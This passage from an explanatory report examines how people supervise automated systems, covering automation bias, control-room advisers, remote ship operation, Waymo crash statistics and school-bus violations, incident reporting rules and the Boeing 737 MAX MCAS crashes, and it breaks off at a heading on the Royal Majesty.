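The evidence for mind wandering as an explanation is mixed. The review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* argues that operators of a system that fails once in 10 million hours underestimate the chance of an error. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested whether more reliable automation makes the mind wander more. Among its 16 participants, mind wandering did not depend on reliability, though it did affect how engaged they were with the task. A sample this small could easily miss a modest effect. Still, this finding and the Volvo result together suggest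 that keeping people attentive is only part of the problem.

Supervision can also delay people who do respond. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers who supervised the automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later than manual drivers, with less time left before a collision. Most manual drivers acted before the hazard fully developed. A supervisor who waits to see whether the car will brake has less time left to act, even if waiting is sensible.

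### Wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to give software's output more weight than the other evidence warrants. It can lead to an error of commission, in which a person acts on bad advice, such as a recommendation to add too little alum at a wastewater plant. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which a person fails to act, for example because the software overlooked a fault.

An adviser can improve average performance and still make people worse at handling its mistakes. In another invented example, operators working alone choose correctly in 90% of cases, however the adviser would have done. The adviser is right in 95% of cases. With its help, operators accept 98% of the good advice and correct 40% of the bad. Their overall success rate is

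0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.951

The adviser has raised the operators' overall success rate from 90% to 95%, but lowered it from 90% to 40% in the cases where its advice is wrong. If those cases include the dangerous ones, the utility may be worse off. An experiment therefore needs to include trials with bad advice and report their results separately.

Air traffic control experiments show how hard it is to isolate the effect of malfunctions. In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, participants handled dense traffic of more than 15 aircraft at a time in three eight-minute phases. They worked first with a high level of automation, then with ordinary tools, and finally with the high level again, but with malfunctions. The automation could, for example, resolve a conflict by slightly changing the speed of the aircraft. Because the malfunctions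 always came last, fatigue or practice could account for part of any difference from the first phase.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* assigned 102 students to each of two levels of automation in simulated air traffic control and studied their return to manual control. This tests a different skill from rejecting bad advice, because a controller who knows the automation has stopped already has the most important piece of information.

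### Alarms and advisers in control rooms

Plant operators may have to find one important alarm among many useless ones. If ripples keep carrying the water in a tank past an alarm threshold of 4.2 metres, the alarm can sound every few seconds. Engineers call this a chattering alarm, and can stop it by letting the alarm clear only when the level falls below 4.1 metres, or by delaying it until the level has stayed above the threshold for a minute. A minute's delay matters little in the earlier chlorine example, where the operator had 35 minutes, but it would make a collision warning useless.

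*Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* describes larger reductions. One analysis found that two main alarms would have been enough during a three-day flood of alarms, and another method cut alarms on helicopter flights by 80%. The paper also mentions an algorithm that traces the causes of alarms on a water-treatment test rig. These figures don't measure how much better operators respond when there are fewer alarms.

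*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of an AI adviser for people running a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant. Of the 48 participants, mostly students, 23 had on-screen procedures and 25 had the adviser. The adviser uses a probabilistic model of the plant to diagnose a fault and recommend a range, such as 4 to 7 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour. A learned controller then proposes a value, such as 5.6, which the system discards if it falls outside the range.

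Participants with the adviser responded faster in two of the three scenarios, but response times did not differ significantly in the third, which was the most complex. Mietkiewicz and colleagues report a lower workload, but the overall workload score did not differ significantly between the groups. The clearest difference was in frustration, which was lower with the adviser.

Participants who used the adviser also scored lower when the researchers questioned them during the scenarios about the plant's current and future state. In questionnaires afterwards, however, the two groups rated their own awareness about equally. If this result holds up, a manager can't find out whether an adviser is weakening operators' awareness of the plant just by asking them.

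The adviser's first diagnosis or remedy could be wrong, but it was designed to correct itself. In the second scenario, it first identified a control valve as the cause, then revised the diagnosis after ten seconds. The three scenarios therefore show little about what operators would do if it stayed wrong. The results also may not fully apply to waterworks, where operators often have more time than in a chemical plant. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest using the adviser when time is short and ordinary procedures when it isn't, which would give waterworks operators more chances to maintain their understanding of the plant.

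### One operator and several ships

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested 32 gamers and ship navigators in a simulated shore control centre. Each participant watched one or three ships for 5 or 30 minutes and then dealt with two critical events. The automation detected one of the problems and handed over control, but the participant had to detect the other. Participants had 20 or 60 seconds to act, and some had a decision support system.

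Performance was worse with three ships, with less time and without decision support. The longer watch affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. Neither gamers nor navigators did better overall, though both had useful skills. The experiment had five factors with two settings each, which makes 32 combinations, and it had 32 participants. That is enough to compare averages for each factor, but too few to show whether, for example, decision support makes up for the burden of two extra ships.

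Twenty seconds may be too short for a person to take over from a ship's automation, even in a simple case. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) cites experiments on highly automated inland vessels in which researchers expected takeovers to need more than 20 seconds in simplified scenarios. It also cites surveys in which respondents estimated that takeovers on merchant ships need on the order of minutes, including the time to reach the controls. These estimates are weaker evidence than measured times. A ship at 15 knots covers about 150 metres in 20 seconds and 2.3 kilometres in five minutes. Those distances may be acceptable in open water, but not in a harbour approach.

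Supervising more ships can also cause operators to attribute information about one ship to another, which Man and Persson describe as "carryover effects". For example, an operator who has just checked that the water is clear to starboard of one ship might turn a different ship to starboard.

When one person supervises six ships, an emergency on one can leave the other five without a supervisor. A colleague then has to take over those five. The colleague must also learn what those ships are doing, a task the staffing calculation for remote assistants left out. *Introducing ROADS* raises the same problem for road vehicles, citing the question of how many extra operators a centre needs when one vehicle in a group requires a takeover.

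### How well laboratory results carry over

Researchers need failures to happen often enough to study. If a system failed once in 1,000 hours, showing one failure to each of 50 participants would take about 50,000 hours, so experimenters make the failure happen within a session of an hour or less. Participants probably also expect something to go wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who had already taken over once in an experiment were faster the next time. An operator who hasn't seen a failure for years may respond more slowly than those drivers did on either occasion.

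Other features of laboratory studies can make people look less capable than they would be on the job. Participants are often students with little practice, and they have no livelihood or passengers at stake. The students in the air traffic study received course credit or 40 Australian dollars, plus a small bonus for performance. In *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), 18 people drove a full-size vehicle remotely around an obstacle course, and 13 reported little or no experience. Each session lasted about 45 minutes, the weather was steady, and the parked vehicles were always in the same places. A professional remote driver would have more practice but would also face rain, traffic and unfamiliar streets.

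Small samples also limit these experiments. Many of the takeover studies that Zhang and colleagues collected had about 20 participants. Even if all 20 responded successfully, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. The student thesis *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* divided 13 people among groups that watched one, three or six ships, so each group had only four or five people if the split was even.

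Some experiments have used experienced staff. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* placed people with substantial expertise in a replica of a power grid control room, but they worked one at a time because of pandemic restrictions. In a real control room, a colleague might question a bad decision, or the whole team might accept it because nobody else objects.

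### Whether training and better displays close the gap

Companies could reply that their staff are trained professionals with better equipment than the volunteers in these studies, and the evidence partly supports this. Sound and vibration shorten takeover times, decision support improved performance in the ship experiment, and the AI adviser made people faster in two of the three plant scenarios. Drivers on real roads often intervened before the assistance disengaged, which suggests at least some people learn where it is likely to fail.

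But expertise alone doesn't remove complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that researchers have observed it in both experts and novices, and the navigators in the ship experiment did no better overall than the gamers. Telling people about a system's limits is also a weak form of training. Instructions did not prevent the crashes on the Volvo test track. Practising a takeover lets people learn what a failure looks like, and regular manual control might preserve the skills that Bainbridge expected to fade. An hour-long experiment can't show how much practice an operator needs over five years.

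Displays could show more clearly when software's output is uncertain. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites evidence that complacency is more likely when a reliable aid doesn't explain its behaviour. The model behind the formaldehyde adviser could show the likelihood of future events, but Mietkiewicz and colleagues warn that too much information could overwhelm operators. Their experiment compared people with and without the adviser, so it can't show whether displaying uncertainty would help. Such a display could also mislead operators if, for example, a level sensor sticks at 3 metres and software that relies on it reports high confidence in a wrong reading.

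The form of a question may also affect how closely a remote assistant looks at the scene. "Is the way round the lorry clear?" suggests an answer and is easy to agree with. Asking the assistant to mark the clear path requires a closer look but takes longer. A company could compare the two by showing assistants recorded scenes in which the software had missed an obstacle and counting how often they noticed it.

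Another approach is to adjust how much the automation does to the supervisor's state. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* tested this with 14 professional controllers who monitored a highly automated sector and intervened only in conflicts or emergencies. For control rooms, *Managing the unexpected* (2025) looks for behaviour that predicts whether an operator will respond correctly to an alarm, so that the operator can get help in time. Both methods need a reliable way to recognize that someone is losing track, which would be hard with the drivers in the Volvo experiments because they appeared to be paying attention.

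Because people catch more failures when failures are common, a utility could add simulated faults to quiet shifts. It could also measure how many its own operators catch, instead of relying on results from students in a simulator. The faults would have to appear only on the displays, and operators would need to treat every alarm as real until they knew otherwise. Even with frequent faults, operators may not detect as many failures as they would under manual control, so the float switch on the tank would still have to work without them.

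## Crash and incident statistics from systems in service

Waymo reports that its driverless cars have about 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. An insurance industry study, which covered earlier years and included milder crashes, found 68% fewer crashes. Other robotaxi companies don't publish enough data for outsiders to make the same comparison, and no similar public record exists for aviation, shipping or water.

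### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its crash counts come from the reports it files with the federal regulator NHTSA. Its human benchmark comes from police reports and traffic data for the same areas, excluding freeways.

The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences. The 95% intervals include random variation in the number of crashes but not uncertainty in the human crash rate.

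| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on three crashes. Waymo classifies severity from police reports and marks a case as unknown until it obtains one, so the count of serious crashes could rise. Three more would lower the reduction to 90%.

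Waymo's percentage reduction in injury crashes is greatest for single-vehicle crashes, where it had 2 and human drivers would have had about 72. The reduction is almost as large at intersections (15 against 404) and smallest for rear-end crashes (88 against 169), which now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, studied crashes from 2021 to 2024 in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the operators' descriptions of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They then compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. The paper is a preprint, and its mileage figures for Waymo come from the company.

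IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the counts needed to check the result. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Smart Cities Dive gives the human rate as 4.06 per million. The reduction is

1 − 1.28/4.06 = 0.68

or 68%. (Engadget reported it as roughly 65% and as a figure for last year.)

If crashes occur at random, a count of 64 has a standard deviation of about √64, or 8. An approximate 95% interval is

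64 ± 1.96 × 8 = 48 to 80 crashes

which is 0.97 to 1.59 per million miles, or a reduction of 61% to 76%. An exact calculation gives 60% to 76%. The human drivers covered 222 billion miles and had roughly 900,000 crashes, so chance variation in their rate hardly matters.

This interval leaves out the uncertainty in deciding which crashes count. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a similar standard to the federal reports. The model classed 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% in the IIHS study. If Waymo's 64 crashes rose in the same proportion, the reduction would be about 61%, so a reasonable change in judgement can affect the estimate almost as much as chance.

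The results also vary by city. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Waymo's own comparison shows 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures may differ because they measure different outcomes over different years, and because the city's police record few crashes without injuries, which would make human drivers look better in the IIHS comparison. Across the four cities, IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's figure.

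### Making the comparison fair

A robotaxi company counts how many of its own cars crash, so the human benchmark has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, while all traffic covered 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. If an analyst used the crash rate as the benchmark, a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would appear to crash more than 70% more often.

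Drivers also leave many crashes unreported. Waymo uses an NHTSA estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse in those comparisons than they should.

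Waymo weights the human crash rate by the areas where its cars drive most, because they may spend more time in some parts of a city, such as downtown, than in others. It cannot do the same for time of day, because the available human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison may favor either Waymo or human drivers, depending on when Waymo's cars drive most.

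Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, including those in which another driver hits a stationary robotaxi. Liability insurance claims come closer to measuring responsibility. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study that Waymo conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and injury claims were 92% lower.

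In the same study, Waymo's reductions in claims were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was with recent human-driven models. This helps answer an objection reported in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), where some critics argue that comparing a new car full of sensors with the average car on the road mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Emergency braking also mainly prevents a car from hitting the one ahead, so it would not easily explain the large reduction at intersections.

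Empty cars are a more serious complication, because a robotaxi without passengers has nobody inside to injure, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Jang found that 52.1% of driverless crashes in the federal reports involved an empty car. In the crashes he compared for severity, someone was injured in 28.1% of those involving a driverless car, and in 43.8% of those where that car had an occupant. The figure for human drivers was 65.6%.

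Waymo replies that its injury counts include people outside the car and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. Airbag deployments in its own cars are about 95% below the human benchmark, which is good evidence that empty cars do not explain most of the improvement. As a rough check, if carrying someone on every trip raised Waymo's injury crashes in the same proportion as in Jang's data, the 82% reduction would fall to about 72%, or to about 59% without the correction for unreported human crashes.

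Sudden braking might also cause crashes that appear to be the other driver's fault. In Jang's sample of more severe rear-end crashes, the automated vehicle hit another about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it, whereas the human ratio is one to one. Unnecessary braking could produce this imbalance. But Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they did human-driven cars, while Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often. Any harm from sudden braking was therefore too small to raise the overall rate at which Waymo's cars were rear-ended above that of human-driven cars.

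### What a low average can hide

A crash rate doesn't count dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody. Waymo's robotaxis have illegally passed stopped school buses, which changes the rate only if a car hits someone. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety figures can serve as public relations by playing down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. But Jonathan Adkins, head of the association of state highway safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that the technology should be judged on consistent data over millions of miles, not on a single viral video.

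Regulators need the average crash rate to tell whether the cars cause more harm than the drivers they replace. They also need the videos, because they may leave a repeated fault uncorrected if they look only at the average.

An average can also hide a higher risk for a small group. Suppose a group accounts for 1% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers, or about ten in Waymo's comparison. If Waymo doubled that group's risk, the group would have about 20 crashes, and the overall reduction could still be 82%. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes for pedestrians, 86% fewer for cyclists and 82% fewer for motorcyclists. These figures suggest that risk isn't being shifted to people outside cars in general, but they don't separate out groups such as children or wheelchair users.

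Waymo's comparison covers 271.3 million miles, which is still too few to judge deaths. A fleet would need to drive 272 to 294 million miles without a death to show a lower rate than the recent national one, and deaths have already occurred in crashes involving Waymo's cars. *Data*, an Arizona newspaper's report on the Phoenix figures, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell and was hit by another car. Infobae describes a later crash in Dallas in which a human driver struck a pedestrian, who was thrown against a Waymo. A comparison that ignores fault would have to count such crashes for both robotaxis and human drivers.

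Waymo accepts that it can't yet compare deaths separately and includes them with serious injuries. It also cites simulations of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are relevant evidence, but they can't show fatal crashes that only the software would cause.

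The average also combines years of software versions. Waymo says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes to draw firm conclusions, and that it checks each release separately before deployment. The crash statistics can confirm that this process has worked so far, but a dangerous update could cause harm long before it changed an average over 271 million miles. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see the restriction to pre-mapped urban roads as a limit on the data. The results are therefore weak evidence of how safe the vehicles would be in snow or on country roads.

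### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese fleets

Waymo's record is weak evidence about other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that in early operations in San Francisco, Waymo crashed less often per mile than its human benchmark, while General Motors' Cruise, which has since closed its robotaxi service, crashed considerably more often. Both samples were small, at about one million driverless miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise.

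IIHS counted 10 police-reportable crashes for Zoox and 50 for Cruise from 2021 to 2024, including crashes with a safety driver aboard. It could not calculate crash rates for either company because, unlike Waymo, neither provided its driverless mileage. Zoox says its vehicles are safer than human drivers but has given no figures to support this.

Engadget reports that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their introduction in Austin, but does not give the number of crashes or the miles driven. Readers need both to judge the claim, particularly because human drivers report only some of their minor crashes. Comparing every Tesla crash, however minor, with only police-reported crashes by human drivers would make Tesla look worse than it is.

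The Chinese fleets appear to have no public crash record from which outsiders could calculate a crash rate. Baidu's 240 million fully driverless kilometres (about 149 million miles) are more than half the distance in Waymo's comparison. A list of Baidu's crashes with consistent definitions could therefore be very informative, but the distance alone does not show how safe the vehicles are.

### Injuries to test drivers

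Workplace records include injuries that crash reports miss because the car hit nothing. A person inside can suffer whiplash, for example, when the car brakes hard for an object that isn't there. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* describes records that the news site TechCrunch obtained from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety agency. They list at least 24 injuries to test drivers from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, including cases at Waymo and Zoox.

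A Waymo braked so hard after detecting children in its path that the test driver needed 175 days off work. In another case, a Waymo unexpectedly reversed, and its turning steering wheel caught and bent the driver's hand until he heard a crack. Zoox test drivers said their modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026.

These records don't give an injury rate, because the companies' test mileage is missing. Engadget notes that they are also incomplete, since OSHA requires reports only in limited circumstances. They don't show how often passengers are hurt, because paying passengers aren't employees. The test cars may also run software that the company hasn't yet approved for public service. Still, the injuries show a braking problem that a company could miss if it counted only collisions.

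### What operators must report

| Sector | Main reports | Would they show that AI contributed? |
|---|---|---|
| Road (US) | Crashes involving automated driving, sent to NHTSA | They show that the system was in use, but often not what it got wrong |
| Aviation | Accidents and listed incidents, plus confidential reports from staff | Sometimes, if the reporter or an investigator identifies the software's role |
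| Shipping | Serious casualties and, in many countries, groundings or loss of steering | Usually only after an investigation |
| Water | Breaches of quality limits, and some cyber incidents | Rarely |

NHTSA's Standing General Order, in force since 2021, requires companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use, as well as some crashes with Level 2 driver assistance. Until 2025, companies had to report even minor contact, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. An amendment that year brought the threshold for property damage closer to the one for human drivers, so a later fall in reports would not by itself show that the cars had improved.

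Raw counts from the order can also mislead because they include many minor crashes. Infobae counts 797 Waymo crashes between March and September 2026, but *Data* reports that only about 10.7% of Waymo's crashes in the year to May 2026 caused an injury. In Waymo's comparison, 41% of crashes between vehicles or with fixed objects changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

Companies also fill in the forms differently. Jang found that Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver when a car is driverless, whereas Cruise entered a remote operator. Searching only for "None" in the reports from 2021 to 2024 returns 455 Waymo crashes and just one crash from another company. Towing is another poor guide to severity. Only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle in 159, because companies recover cars that can't resume driving themselves even when the damage is slight.

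Operators write the crash descriptions and often omit useful facts. In 46.3% of the crashes where a separate field named a police agency, the description did not mention the police and Jang's language model classed the crash as not reportable. IIHS president David Harkey says the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Requiring every company to report its driverless miles would be a simple improvement, since the public could then calculate crash rates for Tesla and Zoox as well.

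Aircraft operators in the United States must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain incidents, including when a flight-control system fails or a crew member becomes too ill to work. European Union law requires pilots, controllers and engineers to report listed safety events, generally within 72 hours. If a pilot collapsed and the Autoland software made an emergency landing, the pilot's illness would therefore trigger a report, but the use of Autoland alone would not.

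Confidential reporting schemes can uncover problems that never become accidents. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which removes names from reports before publishing them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. A pilot could use the system to describe an autopilot that behaved strangely for ten seconds. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports may reflect greater interest in a problem rather than more failures.

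International rules require a ship's country of registration to investigate an accident that involves a death, the loss of the ship or severe pollution. The US Coast Guard also requires reports of unintended groundings and of lost propulsion or steering. Large ships carry a voyage data recorder, which stores information such as radar images, bridge audio and rudder orders. This information could show that a ship turned the wrong way, but investigators would need the navigation software's logs to learn why. A near miss in which the software misjudged another ship might leave no public record.

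Water utilities in the United States report test results and breaches of quality limits to their regulators, but these reports are designed to protect consumers rather than to find faulty controllers. The federal chlorine limit of 4 mg/L applies to a running annual average, so the brief overdose in the tank example might not breach it. A 2022 law directs CISA to require reports of substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours, but this might not cover a learned controller that chooses the wrong dose without any intruder, because that is not a cyberattack. If an operator corrects the dose before anyone falls ill, the only evidence may be in the plant's own data historian.

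## Investigated cases in which software acted on a false reading and people did not correct it

An accident investigation can establish why a particular failure happened, which a crash rate cannot. Investigators recover recordings, interview the people involved and work out the sequence of events, often to the second. In January 2026, for example, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, passed a school bus that was loading children, without hitting anyone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recovered the question the car had sent to a remote assistant and the assistant's wrong answer. Its preliminary findings are in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

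Investigations can't show how often people miss a false reading, because an operator who catches one usually prevents the accident that would have been investigated. The cases investigators hear about also depend on how incidents are detected. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that most of the reports come from Austin because its school buses carry cameras that film passing cars, whereas Atlanta relied on people who happened to see a violation. He expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, and the NTSB's recommendations are not binding.

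### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board came out of a side street in Atlanta towards the right side of a school bus that was letting children off with its red lights flashing. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near the children, and down its left side past the stop sign extended from the bus. NHTSA learned of the incident from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the regulator thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

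Waymo traced the fault to a software release of 20 August, which reached most of its cars in mid-September (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. The false reading was a prediction made by the software, so testing the cameras alone would not have found it.

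Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while analysing a rise in such events, and the company installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. By then, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, a student was still crossing the road, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company in an e-mail, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), whether it had done so and whether it planned a recall.

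The district told CBS News that Waymo refused to pause (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). By 1 December the company had received its 20th citation in Austin, after every car had received the corrected software. On 10 December Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. They already had the new software, so none had to come off the road.

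The fault in the recall report probably doesn't explain all the violations. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, fewer than Austin alone had issued. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta since May. The August release can't have caused any that happened before it.

### A correct stop and a wrong answer

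The incident that the NTSB reconstructed in detail had a different immediate cause, a wrong answer from a remote assistant. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed, the assistant answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed.

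In this case the software had acted correctly, and a person supplied the false reading. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary findings don't explain why the assistant answered "No". The picture may have been poor, or the assistant may have looked too briefly. Other cars driving past may also have suggested that the bus was not loading. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, such as better video, more time or a question that requires the assistant to point out the lights.

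The car had also already stopped, which was its safe state, when it requested help. Waiting for the stop arms to fold away would have caused little delay, while a wrong "No" could put a child in front of a moving car. Engineers could therefore design the car to stay stopped after a "Yes", but not to move on a "No" alone while its own cameras still detected flashing lights. The car would occasionally wait a long time behind a bus with a broken light, but a second assistant could resolve that.

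### Whether the correction worked

More violations followed, including one on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route and appears in the NTSB's findings. The agency later added an incident on 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has solved the problem, covering 2,895 vehicles. It did so because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Austin and Atlanta had already reported 25 violations when Waymo said this, so either NHTSA has learned of many more since or it is counting only some of the early ones.

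Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Austin's 20 citations came in about three and a half months of the autumn term. At that rate, Waymo would have received about 26 more in the four and a half months of school between the end of March and 9 November, so luck can't explain a count of zero. Fewer encounters with school buses could explain it, however. To rule that out, Waymo would need to publish how many stopped buses its cars met and how many they passed.

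The same figures would settle a dispute about how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers. Waymo's chief safety officer told KSAT in December 2025 that the November update had made its cars better than people around school buses. Koopman roughly estimated that the cars were perhaps ten times worse. Waymo also cited its low rate of pedestrian injuries, but that rate excludes illegal passes in which nobody was hurt. Human drivers do not set a high standard either, since five of them passed the same bus as the Waymo on East Oltorf Street.

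The school district was more concerned that the violations kept happening. Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". He said the company had paid each ticket on time, so it knew about the violations. Waymo could have collected data on the district's buses, including their various light patterns, before the term began, but it did so in December, as it told FOX 7 Austin in *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

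The recall query was still open on 20 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports a further recall that day over a similar problem with outdated information. A Waymo had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, something then blocked its view of the officer for a time, and the car was involved in a collision.

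### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. In each, fixed control logic repeatedly acted on false readings from one sensor. The software, called MCAS, was meant to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high. It read the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too large while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS turned the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

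Indonesia's accident investigators found that, before Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, mechanics had fitted a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Soon after take-off, the plane's MCAS software began to push the nose down. Each activation could move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. A pilot could reverse this with a thumb switch, but MCAS acted again five seconds after the pilot released the switch because the sensor reading was still wrong.

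In this cycle, small shortfalls in correction accumulated. If a pilot reverses only 2 of the 2.5 degrees each time, the shortfall after five cycles equals another full MCAS movement. The captain of flight 610 kept the aircraft under control through more than 20 activations. He then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the sea about 12 minutes after take-off.

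The crew had never heard of MCAS because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. Boeing expected pilots to recognize a moving stabilizer and switch off its motor, following an existing checklist, within about four seconds. But the false reading also triggered a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and it made the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagree. In a 2019 review, the NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS had not included these warnings. A message that the two angle sensors disagreed would have been a more useful cue, but it did not work on this aircraft because Boeing's software had tied it to an optional display.

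Another Lion Air crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft the previous evening. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the stabilizer motor and flew on to Jakarta. Their written report didn't mention the shaking control column or that they had saved the flight by switching off the motor, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew learned all the details. If flight 610 had also landed safely, investigators might never have examined the design.

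Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, even though pilots by then knew about MCAS. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the American aviation regulator had told them to use the checklist for a runaway stabilizer. Shortly after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to about 75 degrees, while the right one showed about 15. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the crew agreed to switch off the stabilizer motor about 35 seconds after MCAS first acted. By then the aircraft was flying fast with its nose trimmed down, and air pressure on the tail made the manual wheel too hard to turn. Less than three minutes later, the motor had power again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more before the aircraft crashed.

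Ethiopia's final report attributed the sensor failure to an electrical fault dating from production, whereas the NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor. The main repair is the same whichever explanation is right. The revised MCAS compares the readings from the two sensors and shuts itself off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It also acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too large, and a pilot can always overcome it by pulling on the control column.

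### The Royal Majesty

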